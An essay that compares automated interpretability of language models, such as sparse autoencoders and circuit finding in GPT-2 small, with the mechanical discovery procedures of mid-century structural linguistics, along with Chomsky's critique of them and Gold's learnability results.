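# Automated Interpretability and the Critique of Mechanical Discovery Procedures in Linguistics

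## What the linguists wanted to mechanise and what interpretability researchers automate

Automated interpretability is the use of language models and search algorithms to describe what the parts of a neural network do. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules. They used to do this by hand, one component at a time, and they now automate more and more of the work.

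Linguists in the United States had a similar task in the 1940s and 1950s. They had recordings and transcripts of a language, sometimes one that nobody had described before, and they wanted explicit methods for deriving a grammar from them. Charles Hockett, a leading figure in the field, wanted formal methods that would take a linguist "from scratch to a complete description" of how a language is patterned. Noam Chomsky quoted that line in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), where he argued that linguists should expect less of linguistic theory. He used the term "discovery procedure" for a practical, mechanical method of producing a grammar from a body of utterances, and he doubted that anyone would find an interesting one. How many linguists wanted such a method is disputed. *Empirical Discovery in Linguistics* quotes a flat denial that Hockett, Leonard Bloomfield, Zellig Harris or Rulon Wells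 was at all concerned with developing one.

### Corpus, phoneme, morpheme, distribution

A corpus is the finite body of recorded utterances or text from which an analysis starts. One English example is the Manchester Corpus, which contains regular recordings of twelve mothers talking with their two- to three-year-old children. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) used it to compare children with language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* says that American linguists of the 1920s to 1950s championed techniques for turning corpora into structural descriptions, and that this work became practicable only later, with cheap, fast computers.

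A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes words in a language. "Life" and "rife" are different words that differ only in their first sound, so English has separate phonemes for *l* and *r*. The *p* in "pin" comes with a puff of air that the *p* in "spin" lacks, but that difference never separates two English words, and the two sounds never occur in the same surroundings, so linguists treat them as one phoneme. The procedure is not entirely mechanical, because somebody has to know that "life" and "rife" are two words and not two pronunciations of one. In Harris's phonology, as the linguist Bruce Nevin describes it, native speakers make that judgment.

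A morpheme is a smallest meaningful unit of a language. "Walked" contains two, "walk" and the past tense ending. Linguists wanted a method for harder cases, such as whether "persist" and "person" each contain one morpheme or two. Zellig Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, argued that thinking about the meanings would not settle this, and looked instead at which other words contain the same pieces. English has "consist" and "resist", and also "pertain", "contain" and "retain", so "per-" and "-sist" both recur in a regular pattern and "persist" divides in two. "Person" does not fit a pattern like this, so it is a single morpheme.

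A unit's distribution is the set of contexts in which it occurs. In "periodicity" and "simplicity", for example, the ending "-ity" follows "-ic", so that context is part of its distribution. Harris pointed out that a linguist who had only such words could have stated the relation between the two endings before logicians began to use "analyticity", and the new word would have fitted the statement. A grammar is likewise supposed to start from a finite corpus and cover sentences outside it.

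### One sentence inside a network

The standard example in interpretability is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with its last word missing. An English speaker will say "Mary", and GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the same word. Researchers call the task indirect object identification because the missing word names the person who receives the drink.

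A language model computes a score, or logit, for every word that could come next. To measure the behaviour, researchers subtract the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary", so a positive difference means the model scores the correct name higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a difference of 3.55 for GPT-2 on sentences of this type.

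GPT-2 small processes the sentence in twelve layers, and at each word every layer produces a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation on that input. A neuron with an activation of 2.3 at "Mary" and zero at "store" often responds to more than names. It may also be active on dates or on closing brackets in computer code. Researchers call a neuron that encodes several unrelated things polysemantic.

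The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a response to this problem. It is a small second network that rewrites a layer's list of activations, $x$, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The $d_i$ are the directions, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly direction $i$ is present on this input, and $b$ is a constant. In a common version, training minimises

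$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

so the SAE pays for errors in the copy and also for every direction it uses. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. With the penalty in place most of the $f_i$ are zero on any one word. Each direction is a feature, and the hope is that a feature stands for one thing where a neuron stood for several.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found features in the later layers of GPT-2 small that sharply raise the logit of a name from earlier in the text. At the end of the example sentence, such a feature would raise the logit of "Mary". A label describes in ordinary language what a feature responds to or does, and the label for this one might be "predicts a name already mentioned".

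Features and neurons are parts, and a circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a circuit by treating the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. A circuit is then any subgraph with at least one path from input to output. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for the Mary and John sentence. Its parts are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The circuit contains 18 of the model's 144 heads, in six groups, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). One group copies into the prediction the name that the second clause does not repeat.

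Researchers find out which heads matter by interfering with them. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with a fixed value, such as zero, and measure how the score changes. In patching, they replace it with the activation from a different sentence. For example, they run the network on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and save the output of one head. Then they run the original sentence again, with the saved output in place of that head's normal one. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, the head was carrying information about which name to produce. If the lead doesn't change, the head probably wasn't carrying that information, at least for this pair of sentences.

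The same trick tests a whole circuit by leaving its heads alone and giving every other head its activation from a corrupted input. With all 144 heads corrupted, GPT-2's score falls from 3.55 to −3.55, so the wrong name leads by as much as the right one did before. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* reports 3.62 for a circuit that its own method found and 4.11 for the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Both are above the intact network's score, and the paper counts this as an improvement. It is an improvement on the task, but a circuit that does better than GPT-2 is a slightly inaccurate description of GPT-2.

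### The two ambitions

| | Structural linguistics | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Recorded utterances | A trained network and its activations on text |
| Units | Phonemes, morphemes and classes of them | Neurons, features, attention heads |
| Evidence about a unit | Its distribution | The inputs that activate it, and the effect of ablating or patching it |
| Result | A grammar | Labels and circuits |

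The bottom row leaves out a difference. A grammar yields new sentences that a speaker can accept or reject, and researchers can similarly run a circuit on new inputs. But a label is only a phrase, so a person or another model has to work out what it implies for the next input before there is a prediction to test.

Scale is the main reason to automate. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small as the usual reference set. There are twelve, one for each of twelve positions in the network, and each has 24,576 features, about 32 times the number of coordinates in the layer it rewrites. Someone who spent one minute on each of the 294,912 features, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost two and a half years, and GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards. All of these features already have automatically generated labels.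 Circuits are even harder to study by hand, because the 144 attention heads alone have about 10<sup>43</sup> possible subsets, and each proposed circuit then needs an explanation of what its parts do. Haklay and colleagues describe human expertise as the bottleneck in this work, which has usually taken several researchers a good deal of time.

Harris recognised a version of this difficulty in *Methods in Structural Linguistics*, in passages reproduced in Buccellati's *Zellig Harris* (2014). He observed that a corpus large enough to contain nearly all the morphemes of a language would still not contain all the environments of each one. Similarly, a researcher can list all the features of an SAE but can never check one of them on every possible text.

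Some researchers have already applied the idea of a discovery procedure to language models themselves, rather than to their interpretation. Portelance and Jasbi (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, propose that a language model can serve as a discovery procedure, with the untrained architecture as the linguistic theory, the training text as the corpus, and the trained network as the resulting grammar. Vázquez Martínez and Yang raise the same possibility and test 45 models' use of "the" and "a" against two benchmarks that young children meet. No model trained on a childlike amount of text met both, but two trained on vastly more did.

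If the trained network is a grammar, nobody can read it. Portelance and Jasbi concede this, writing that existing methods for extracting linguistic knowledge from a network depend on strong assumptions about what to look for. Their proposal ends with the trained network, which is where automated interpretability starts. Neither work applies the idea to the procedures that label features and find circuits. That comparison is an argument to test against the evidence, and there is no settled literature on it.

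### Autonomy, correctness, uniqueness

People who call an analysis automatic may mean that it runs without a person. They may also assume that its output is correct, or that it is the only correct output. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

On autonomy, Harris acknowledged that his procedures were not a laboratory schedule and that working linguists take "unnumbered short cuts and intuitive or heuristic guesses". Interpretability researchers sometimes describe their own work as freer of these. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability research, presents the field as a bottom-up study of small pieces "without an a priori theory". *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues instead that even unsupervised methods, which assume less than others, still assume which parts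 of a network are worth studying, and that the rest of the analysis fails if that assumption is wrong. The second view fits the Mary and John case better, because someone decided to look at attention heads and someone set the SAE's size at 24,576. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* calls the number of features a "knob" that changes the resolution at which a researcher sees the model. A pipeline can run unattended once a person has chosen that number, but its results still depend on the choice.

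A fully automatic procedure can still be wrong. Suppose a labelling model receives the example sentence and fifty more in which a woman gets the drink. It may well produce the label "female names" for a feature that promotes whichever name is not repeated, a mistake that a single sentence with the names exchanged would expose. A less obvious error is to treat a label that correctly describes the texts on which a feature is active as a description of what the network does with the feature. Harris drew a similar distinction between two senses in which a linguistic structure can be real. It can hold in the language, as a true statement about the recorded data, and it can also exist in the speakers, which is a separate factual question that distributional analysis does not directly investigate.

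Harris also accepted that an analysis need not be unique. Two linguists with the same material might arrive at different phonemes, and he saw no harm in this as long as both made their choices explicit, since each system could then be mapped onto the other. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations that conflict, either because they posit different algorithms or because they put the same algorithm in different places. In networks small enough to check every candidate, they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour without error, and several interpretations of a single circuit. Harris's reassurance does not cover such conflicts, because two incompatible accounts of how GPT-2 arrives at "Mary" could lead an engineer to alter different parts of the network.

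Chomsky doubted that a practical, mechanical method could get from the corpus to a correct grammar. In a footnote to *Syntactic Structures*, he remarked that the basic question would stay the same if linguists settled for a small set of correct grammars instead of a single one.

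## How structural linguists tried to derive a grammar from a corpus

Zellig Harris, who taught Chomsky at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the fullest account of how to derive a grammar from recorded speech. His *Methods in Structural Linguistics* came out in 1951 and became a standard text, according to the National Academies' *Zellig Sabbatai Harris*. Most chapters of *Structural linguistics* (Harris, 1969), a reprint under a shorter title, have a purpose, a procedure and a result. Other linguists also favored formal statements. Bernard Bloch published a set of postulates for phonemic analysis in 1948, and Hockett's line about working "from scratch" comes from the 1952 paper "A Formal Statement of Morphemic Analysis".

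### From recordings to phonemes

The linguist starts by recording utterances, preferably in a single dialect or style, and cuts each one into short stretches of sound, called segments. The first cuts can be arbitrary, because later steps can move them and because, as Harris pointed out, linguists need segments before they can compare how segments are distributed. At this stage every segment is unique, because no two stretches of recorded speech are exactly alike.

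The linguist next decides which segments count as the same. Harris used a pair test with two native speakers. Suppose the recordings contain two slightly different *l* sounds and an *r*. One speaker says "life" with the first *l*, "life" with the second, and "rife", several times each, and the other speaker guesses which one it was. If the listener can reliably tell "rife" from "life", *r* and *l* are distinct. If the listener cannot tell one "life" from the other, the two *l* sounds are free variants, and the linguist groups them together. Harris stressed that the listener has to tell sounds apart but does not have to report any meanings.

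That detail matters for the order of the steps. Harris wrote in a 1941 review, quoted at length by Nevin (2002) in *Foreword*, that two sounds in the same environment belong to different phonemes if the difference between them distinguishes one morpheme from another. By that definition, a linguist would need some morphemes to find the phonemes, but the morphemes are supposed to come later. With the pair test, the linguist can ask a listener instead. Hockett insisted in 1942 that "There is no circularity", a line quoted by Newmeyer (2020) in *discovery procedures vs. diagnostics*, a message to a linguists' mailing list. Hockett wrote that no grammatical fact goes into the analysis of the sounds.

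The linguist then reduces the number of units by looking for sounds in complementary distribution, meaning sounds that never occur in the same surroundings, such as the *p* sounds of "pin" and "spin". Such sounds can share a phoneme but don't have to. The *p* of "spin" and the *t* of "tin" are also in complementary distribution, since one always follows *s* and the other begins a word, so distribution alone would allow a linguist to group them together. Harris's chapter on phonemes therefore lists further criteria, including the number of phonemes that result, how freely they combine, and whether the sounds in each one resemble each other in a symmetrical way. These criteria can conflict, and Yuen Ren Chao had argued in 1934 that one language can have several workable phoneme analyses.

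Nevin reports that in 1953 Bloch tried to derive the contrasts between sounds from their distribution, without relying on a listener. In an earlier article, according to Newmeyer, Bloch had to find the phonemes directly from the sounds, with no other information, and this strictness led him to an analysis that even Martin Joos, who approved of the article, recognised as counterintuitive.

### From phonemes to morphemes

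Once the utterances are strings of phonemes, the linguist looks for stretches that recur in a regular pattern, as "per-" and "-sist" do in "persist", "pertain" and "consist". English speakers can usually guess these stretches in advance, so a language in which guessing fails is a better test. Harris gave the example of Cherokee verbs, which have scores of prefixes that mark who does what to whom. No small set of sounds in these prefixes regularly means "I" or "you".

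He collected words that had different stems but could appear in the same surroundings, and assumed that they shared a morpheme somewhere in the prefix. By comparing sets of such words, he reduced the subject prefixes to combinations of six morphemes. He identified one of them, *n*, in "I and another are cleaning" before he could say what it meant. In "you and I are hungry" it seemed to mean "you". He eventually glossed it as roughly "another person, you as first choice", and warned that speakers might have no such meaning in mind. Similarly, training produces the direction for an SAE feature first, and somebody has to find a label for it afterwards.

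Harris saw that linguists could use the test of patterned recurrence to check a proposed division of an utterance into morphemes, but not to find one. He wanted a procedure that would produce the division, and he outlined one in 1954 and published the full version in 1955.

### The successor count

The procedure works through an utterance from left to right. The linguist takes its first phoneme, collects all the utterances that begin with the same phoneme, and counts how many different phonemes come second in them. Then the linguist does the same for the first two phonemes, the first three, and so on. If the utterance is $p_1 p_2 p_3 \dots$, the successor count at position $n$ is

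$$S_n = \#\{x : \text{some utterance in the corpus begins } p_1 p_2 \dots p_n x\}$$

and the linguist puts a tentative boundary after position $n$ if $S_n > S_{n-1}$ and $S_n > S_{n+1}$. Only the number of different successors counts. It makes no difference how often each one occurs.

The method is based on the idea that the number of possible next phonemes falls within a word and rises again at its end. Harris found that about 29 phonemes can begin an English word. Depending on the first phoneme, between 6 and 18 can come second, and by the fifth position usually only one to three can. After the word ends, nearly any phoneme can follow.

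Harris worked with phonemes, but Nevin notes that ordinary English spelling is good enough for a first segmentation. The example below uses a corpus of eleven written words: able, ape, beatable, fixable, read, readable, reading, reads, red, rope, ripe. The counts for "readable" are as follows.

| Letters so far | Letters that can follow | Count |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | a, b, f, r | 4 |
| r | e, i, o | 3 |
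| re | a, d | 2 |
| rea | d | 1 |
| read | a, i, s | 3 |
| reada | b | 1 |
| readab | l | 1 |
| readabl | e | 1 |

The only peak comes after "read", so the procedure divides "readable" into "read" and "able". It also cuts "reading" and "reads" in the right place. It does all this without using a dictionary or the meanings of the words.

Counting forwards gives no boundary in "beatable" or "fixable". Only one word in the list begins with *b* and only one with *f*, so every count of possible next letters after the first letter is 1. To fix this, Harris also counted backwards from the end of the utterance. Two different letters can come before a final "e", one before "le", one before "ble", three before "able" (*d*, *t* and *x*) and one before "table". The count peaks at "able", which correctly divides "beatable" into "beat" and "able".

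The backward count also peaks at "pe", which wrongly splits "rope" into "ro" and "pe". Three different letters precede "pe", in "ape", "ripe" and "rope", while two precede "e" and only one precedes "ope". Accepting a cut from either direction gives both "beat-able" and "ro-pe", and requiring both directions to agree gives neither. Even with only eleven words, the analyst has to choose between these rules, and the counts don't determine which to use.

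Forward counting also produces errors. In the list cab, can, cap, car, cat, one letter can follow "c", five can follow "ca" and none can follow "cat", so the procedure divides "cat" into "ca" and "t". A longer list would not necessarily fix this, because English has more consonants than vowels and a vowel often follows an initial consonant, so counts tend to rise after the vowel whether or not a morpheme ends there. One of Harris's corrections was to count every vowel among the successors twice.

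Harris also reported errors on real sentences. The procedure split "The taxi" into four pieces, with false boundaries on both sides of the *s* sound in "taxi". It missed the boundary before the past tense ending in "It disturbed me". In "The silo walls were up", the forward and backward counts both put a boundary in the middle of "silo", because "the sigh" can begin a sentence and "low walls were up" can end one. Harris dealt with such mistakes by checking whether the pieces behaved like morphemes elsewhere, so he still needed the old criterion to confirm the divisions suggested by the successor count.

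Even the word "peak" needs interpretation. In "He's quicker", Harris's counts after the four phonemes of "he's" were 9, 14, 29 and 29. Neither 29 is greater than the other, so the rule above gives no boundary. Harris read the plateau as two boundaries, one after "he" and one after the *s*. This is correct, and he could defend it on the grounds that 29 is also the count at the end of a complete utterance, but he had still added a rule for a case that the first rule missed.

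### From morphemes to sentences

The remaining steps group morphemes into classes and describe sentences as sequences of classes. The method is substitution. If both "Where did the child go?" and "Where did the young boy go?" occur in English, then "child" and "young boy" belong to the same substitution class. Lin (2000), in *The transformations of transformations*, explains the procedure with this example, and shows how it leads to equations:

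$$A\,N = N \qquad D\,A = A$$

The equation $A\,N = N$ means that an adjective followed by a noun can stand wherever a noun can. Similarly, $D\,A = A$ means that an adverb followed by an adjective can stand wherever an adjective can, so "very old" can replace "old". An analyst can apply an equation to its own result. Applying the second equation repeatedly shows that $D\,D\,A$ can also replace $A$, which covers "very very old" and longer strings of the same kind. A few equations can therefore describe sentences that are not in the corpus. By working from small groups of words to larger ones, the linguist eventually arrives at a formula for each type of sentence.

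Harris (1946), in *From morpheme to utterance*, called this "a formalized procedure", but his footnotes show that it involves many choices. Hardly any two words have exactly the same distribution. For example, people write poems and wire houses, but they seldom write houses or wire poems. A linguist who classified words by every such difference would separate "poem" from "house" and "write" from "wire", and would need a separate statement for each pair. Harris ignored the difference and could therefore make one statement about nouns and verbs.

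Harris also had to choose which surroundings to use when defining word classes. Words that can precede "-ing" form one class, and words that can follow "un-" form another. The two classes only partly overlap, since "cover" belongs to both but "happy" belongs only to the second. Harris preferred "-ing" because the resulting classes were more useful in the rest of the grammar. But the linguist has not yet written the rest of the grammar, so the choice depends on foresight or a willingness to revise it later.

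Some substitutions are misleading. In "I know John will come", "certainly" can replace "know John" and leave a good English sentence, but the two are not the same kind of phrase. A linguist who already knew how the sentence divides into phrases could rule this out. Harris was trying to find that structure, so he declined to use such knowledge and looked for other ways to exclude the substitution.

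*Methods* is less strictly one-directional than Hockett's remark suggests. After the chapters on morphemes, Harris reconsiders the earlier grouping of sounds, and a late chapter ends with a "Reconsideration of Previous Results". A linguist following the book would work up through the levels and then go back to revise the earlier results.

### What the procedures take from people

Someone has to choose the corpus first, and the choice affects the result. The successor count for "ca" depends on which words are in the list, just as the texts a researcher runs through a network determine which activations there are to explain. For the full-scale version, Harris needed many utterances with the same opening, such as "he's coming", "he's crazy" and "he's cured" to count the successors of "he's c-". A very large corpus might supply these, but in practice he elicited many of them from an informant,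 a native speaker who answers a linguist's questions.

Harris stated that his procedure, with its corrections and the final test, gives the morphemes "without any reference to meaning or informant response". That is true of the counting, which a computer could do, and Harris published a report on a computer test in 1967. But the whole route from speech to morphemes does depend on informant response, because the counting starts from phonemes, and the phonemes come from a listener's judgments about which utterances are the same.

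Nevin treats those judgments as the foundation of Harris's linguistics. Distributional analysis can give a more economical representation of the contrasts that speakers perceive, but on this view it doesn't create them. Nevin also identifies a second kind of judgment, about whether an utterance belongs to the language at all or in what contexts it would be acceptable. The substitution procedure often depends on it. To find out what sort of adjective fits in "He's a peculiar fellow", Harris suggested replacing "peculiar" with "older" and seeing whether the result is still an English utterance. The alternative was to search a large collection of recorded sentences for an example. Harris called the two methods "epistemologically equivalent", which they are if the corpus is large enough. Failing to find "older fellow" in a small corpus proves very little, whereas a speaker can judge the phrase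 immediately.

These contributions are modest compared with writing a grammar, since a person can say whether two words sound the same without knowing what a phoneme is. A procedure that turned such judgments into a grammar would still be a remarkable achievement if the linguist running it added nothing more. Harris did add more when he made his choices about vowels, plateaus and "-ing".

### What Harris intended

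Historians usually present Harris as the leading seeker of mechanical discovery procedures. As early as 1965, Emmon Bach's *Structural Linguistics and the Philosophy of Science* described him as the man who codified the methods of structural linguistics and a leading proponent of the goals that Chomsky attacked. In 2020, the linguist Adam Tallman wrote on the mailing list that he had found no obvious textual support for Chomsky's interpretation, and asked whether there was any. Newmeyer, a historian of the field, replied that there was plenty. He recommended "From Phoneme to Morpheme" and "From Morpheme to Utterance" to anyone who wanted to see discovery procedures "carried to an extreme", and said of *Methods* that "the whole book is devoted to discovery procedures".

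Like Harris's critics, Lin attributes discovery procedures to him. Lin also calls the techniques for finding phonemes and morphemes mechanical, but defends the enterprise as a way to learn about language and the mind.

Other scholars think this is a misreading. Andrew Garrett answered Newmeyer by citing a dissertation by Thomas Ryckman, whose second chapter argues in detail that "discovery procedures" does not accurately describe what the structuralists did. In *A minimalist program for linguistics*, Nevin disputes the received view that Harris wanted to derive grammars mechanically and without reference to meaning, arguing that his writings show a lifelong concern with meaning. The logician Henry Hiż writes in *Zellig S. Harris*, a memoir, that *Methods* made Harris famous "often for the wrong reasons". In a chapter of Kibbee's *Chomskyan (R)evolutions* (2010), Nevin reports that Harris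 thought of himself more as a methodologist than as a linguist. That would explain why he wrote a book full of procedures, even if he didn't expect anyone to run them from start to finish.

Several passages in Harris's own writing support this side. He allowed for guesses and short cuts on the first page of *Methods*, and accepted that two linguists could reach different analyses. A few pages later, in a passage that Buccellati reproduces, he went further: "The particular methods described in this book are not essential." He did want linguists to define their units and relations by distribution, and to do so unambiguously, consistently and in a way that others can check. Harris similarly wrote in the 1946 article that its method involved no new operations and merely put on paper the substitution techniques that every linguist already used.

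These passages suggest that the procedures in *Methods* were mainly meant for justifying an analysis rather than finding one. A linguist could guess at a morpheme, but then had to show that the stated steps could have derived it from the data. Nevin reads Harris this way.

The reading fits most of *Methods* but not the successor count in Harris's 1955 article. In that article, Harris distinguished a criterion that checks a division from a procedure that yields one. He called having only the criterion "the chief difficulty" and offered the procedure as the solution, so he clearly wanted a method of discovery for that one step. Newmeyer is therefore right about the article, but his description is less well supported when he extends it to the whole book. No passage cited by either side shows Harris promising a method that would take a corpus and return its one correct grammar.

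## The case against discovery procedures, and the replies

Chomsky had tried to build a discovery procedure himself. A footnote in *Syntactic Structures* lists his 1953 paper, "Systems of Syntactic Analysis", among works with that goal, alongside work by Bloch, Harris, Hockett and Wells. Portelance and Jasbi report that his algorithm was too complex to attract many followers. He gave up on the approach in 1953. Lin quotes a recollection from the 1970s in which Chomsky said that some of his most exciting results, on English auxiliary verbs, had come from work "entirely divorced" from the procedures he was developing at the time.

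He set out his reasons in the book's sixth chapter, about eleven pages on what linguists can reasonably expect from a theory of language. People often cite the chapter as an account of how children learn a language, but David Lightfoot points out in his introduction to the 2002 edition of *Syntactic Structures* that it does not discuss children.

### Three things to ask of a theory

Chomsky treated a grammar as a scientific theory. Physicists use laws about things like electrons to explain a finite number of observations and predict new ones. Linguists likewise start from a finite corpus and use rules about phonemes and phrases to predict which other sentences belong to the language. Since a vast number of grammars fit any corpus, Chomsky also required that native speakers accept the sentences a grammar generates, and that the grammar follow from a general theory that defines terms such as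 "phoneme" the same way for every language.

He then distinguished three possibilities for how much the general theory should help in arriving at a particular grammar. Each requires a practical, mechanical method.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery procedure | A corpus | The grammar |
| Decision procedure | A corpus and one proposed grammar | Yes or no: whether it is the best grammar |
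| Evaluation procedure | A corpus and two proposed grammars | The better of the two |

Given the list of eleven words used earlier to illustrate Harris's successor count, a discovery procedure would return the correct division of every word. A decision procedure, given the same list and an analysis that splits "rope" into "ro" and "pe", would report that the analysis is incorrect. An evaluation procedure would compare that analysis with one that leaves "rope" whole and rank the second higher. It could do this even if both analyses had other mistakes and nobody had yet thought of the right one.

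Chomsky thought it unreasonable to ask for more than an evaluation procedure. He suspected that anyone who attempted a discovery procedure would end up in a "maze" of increasingly complex techniques that still left important questions unanswered. Harris's successor count is some evidence for this, since it had already acquired a double count for vowels and a special reading of plateaus. Chomsky also pointed out that few sciences have a general, mechanical method even for choosing between theories that fit the same data, so an evaluation procedure for grammars would already be an unusual achievement.

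The word "practical" is essential to the argument. If linguists agreed to prefer the shortest adequate grammar, they would have an evaluation procedure, because anyone can count symbols. Chomsky noted that they would also, strictly speaking, have a discovery procedure. They could list every possible sequence of symbols in order of length, test each one for adequacy, and stop at the first success. But an alphabet of thirty symbols gives about 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> sequences of exactly twenty symbols. A computer that tested a billion every second would need eleven trillion years to test them all, and a grammar of English is much longer than twenty symbols.

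With unlimited time, then, a measure like length would provide all three procedures. They differ in how long the search takes, so a much better way of searching could change Chomsky's conclusion.

### Phonemes and morphemes that depend on each other

Linguists who wanted to build a grammar up from sounds had to keep the levels apart, or they would define phonemes and morphemes in terms of each other. Harris's pair test was one way to keep them apart. But Kenneth Pike argued in 1947 that phonemic analysis has grammatical prerequisites.

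American English shows why a linguist might want to mix the levels. Many Americans pronounce "metal" and "medal" alike, with a quick tap of the tongue in the middle. "Metallic" has a clear *t* in that position, and "medallion" has a clear *d*. A linguist who goes only by the sound might assign the tap to *d* in both words, but would then need two forms of the morpheme "metal", one with *d* and one with *t*. If the tap counts as *t* in "metal" and *d* in "medal", each morpheme has one form, and a single rule for pronouncing *t* and *d* between vowels covers these words and many others. The second analysis is neater, but it uses the morphemes to identify the phonemes.

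Chomsky's solution was for the linguist to propose tentative sets of phonemes and tentative sets of morphemes independently, instead of deriving one level from the other. This avoids circularity because the linguist can write down either set without knowing the other. The phonemes and morphemes of the language are then defined as the compatible pair of sets that gives the simplest overall grammar. In the example, the linguist would compare a grammar with one form of "metal" and a pronunciation rule against a grammar that lists two forms.

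Chomsky acknowledged that the solution gives no method for finding the right pair. A thousand tentative sets of phonemes and a thousand of morphemes would give a million pairs to compare. He replied that no other theory of phonemes or morphemes offered a direct, mechanical method either. He thought that once linguists settled for an evaluation procedure, they had little reason to object to mixing levels.

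He also rejected the idea that higher units are literally made of lower ones. "Walked" supports that idea, since it consists of "walk" followed by a *t* sound that marks the past tense. "Took" does not. One could say that its vowel is the past tense morpheme, but then the verb would be *t* and *k* with a gap between them, and "take" would need a present tense vowel to fill the gap. Chomsky avoided this by describing the word on two levels:

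| Morphemes | Sounds |
|---|---|
| walk + past | "walked" |
| take + past | "took" |

Rules connect the two columns. The rule for "walked" is very general and the rule for "took" is not, but both words contain the same morpheme, "past". Hockett had objected in 1954 to a similar proposal because it hid the resemblance between "take" and "took", which share two consonants. Chomsky answered that the rule for "took" could capture the resemblance by changing only the vowel. The grammar can then combine this rule with those for "shake" and "shook" and "forsake" and "forsook".

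### Finding a grammar and justifying it

Chomsky felt no obligation to explain where proposed grammars come from. Linguists could use "intuition, guess-work, all sorts of partial methodological hints", and past experience. He wanted an objective way to evaluate a grammar once somebody had proposed it.

He made the same point from the other direction in a paper first presented in 1958, which Lin quotes. A mechanical procedure does not justify its results, because it is easy to invent one that produces nonsense. For example, a linguist could define a morpheme as any sequence of three phonemes. If we apply this rule to letters instead of phonemes, "readable" becomes "rea-dab-le". The procedure is explicit and general, it makes no use of meaning, and any two linguists who followed it would get the same result. We can tell that it is a bad procedure only by comparing its results with what speakers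 know about their language. A good procedure needs the same check, and we trust its results because they pass.

This objection applies to Harris even if, as Nevin thinks, the procedures in *Methods* were only for justifying an analysis. Chomsky opposed that use too. In 1959 he called it "a rather peculiar idea" that justifying a grammar should mean showing that mechanical procedures could have produced it.

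How a linguist found a grammar sometimes matters. If someone tries a thousand grammars on one corpus and publishes the one that fits best, the good fit may well be luck, and readers can't allow for that unless they know about the other 999. The remedy is to test the grammar on new material. Chomsky's first requirement provides such a test, because speakers can judge sentences that weren't used to choose the grammar.

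He accepted procedures as aids. In another footnote he wrote that even partly adequate ones might give a working linguist "valuable hints" or narrow the possibilities to a few grammars that an evaluation procedure could then compare. He objected to treating a manual of useful techniques as a theory of language, or expecting the theory to supply the techniques.

Chomsky also thought that some linguists had promised more than they delivered. His main example was Hockett's paper about working "from scratch". According to Chomsky, Hockett described some formal properties of an analysis into morphemes and then proposed a criterion for the "relative efficiency" of two such analyses. This is an evaluation procedure, in which the linguist picks the more efficient analysis and chooses arbitrarily among equally efficient ones. If Chomsky's reading is right, it explains the dispute over what Hockett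 wanted. Hockett's stated aim is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had no interest in discovery procedures, but the method he worked out is not one.

### Reasons for doubt, and no proof

Chomsky called the goal of a discovery procedure "very questionable" in 1957, but he did not prove it impossible or claim then that he had. He wrote that linguists would have to develop and compare theories of the different kinds to find out whether he was right. He also conceded that someone who accepts abstract, interdependent levels can still hope for a practical discovery procedure.

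The argument from "took" is more conclusive but applies to fewer procedures. A procedure that only cuts up the stream of sound and sorts the pieces into classes will never return "take + past", because no piece of "took" is the past tense. But a mechanical procedure could also propose abstract units and rules and test them against the corpus, and the argument gives no reason to think that such a procedure would fail. By 1965 Chomsky was more confident, and wrote that the structuralists' methods were "intrinsically incapable" of yielding what speakers know, but he was still referring to their particular methods, not every possible one.

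He also knew of a reason for optimism. Looking back in the 1970s, he called every child an "existence proof", because children with limited and differing experience of a language arrive at nearly the same knowledge of it. Some process must therefore lead from experience to a grammar. But linguists may not be able to write that process down, and it may not work on a corpus alone, since a child may start with a great deal of innate knowledge about what languages are like.

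E. Mark Gold gave a real impossibility proof in this area ten years after the book. Scholz, in *Gold’s theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* (2004), states the best-known result, which is that no learner can identify every language in a class "in the limit from text" if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. "Text" means a sequence of sentences from the language in which every sentence eventually appears, with no information about which strings are ungrammatical. "In the limit" means that the learner may guess wrongly at first but must eventually settle on a correct grammar.

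Languages whose sentences are strings of the letter *a* illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the learner keeps hearing just "a". The language might contain only that sentence, so the learner must eventually guess that it does. Then "aa" appears, and after enough repetition the learner must guess the language with exactly those two sentences. Then "aaa" appears, and so on. If this continues forever, every string of *a*'s appears, so the sequence is a text for the infinite language that contains them all. But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that language.

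Gold's proof does not settle the question about linguists. Its learner has to cope with every language in a very broad class, presented in any order, and human languages may belong to a much narrower class. The theorem also assumes that the learner is never told which strings are ungrammatical. Gold also considered a learner with an "informant" who labels strings as grammatical or not, and Portelance and Jasbi note that far larger classes then become learnable. Harris's informants could supply such judgments. But Gold's positive results are no more practical than listing grammars by length, because his learner can succeed by working through a list of all the grammars and keeping the first one that fits the evidence so far.

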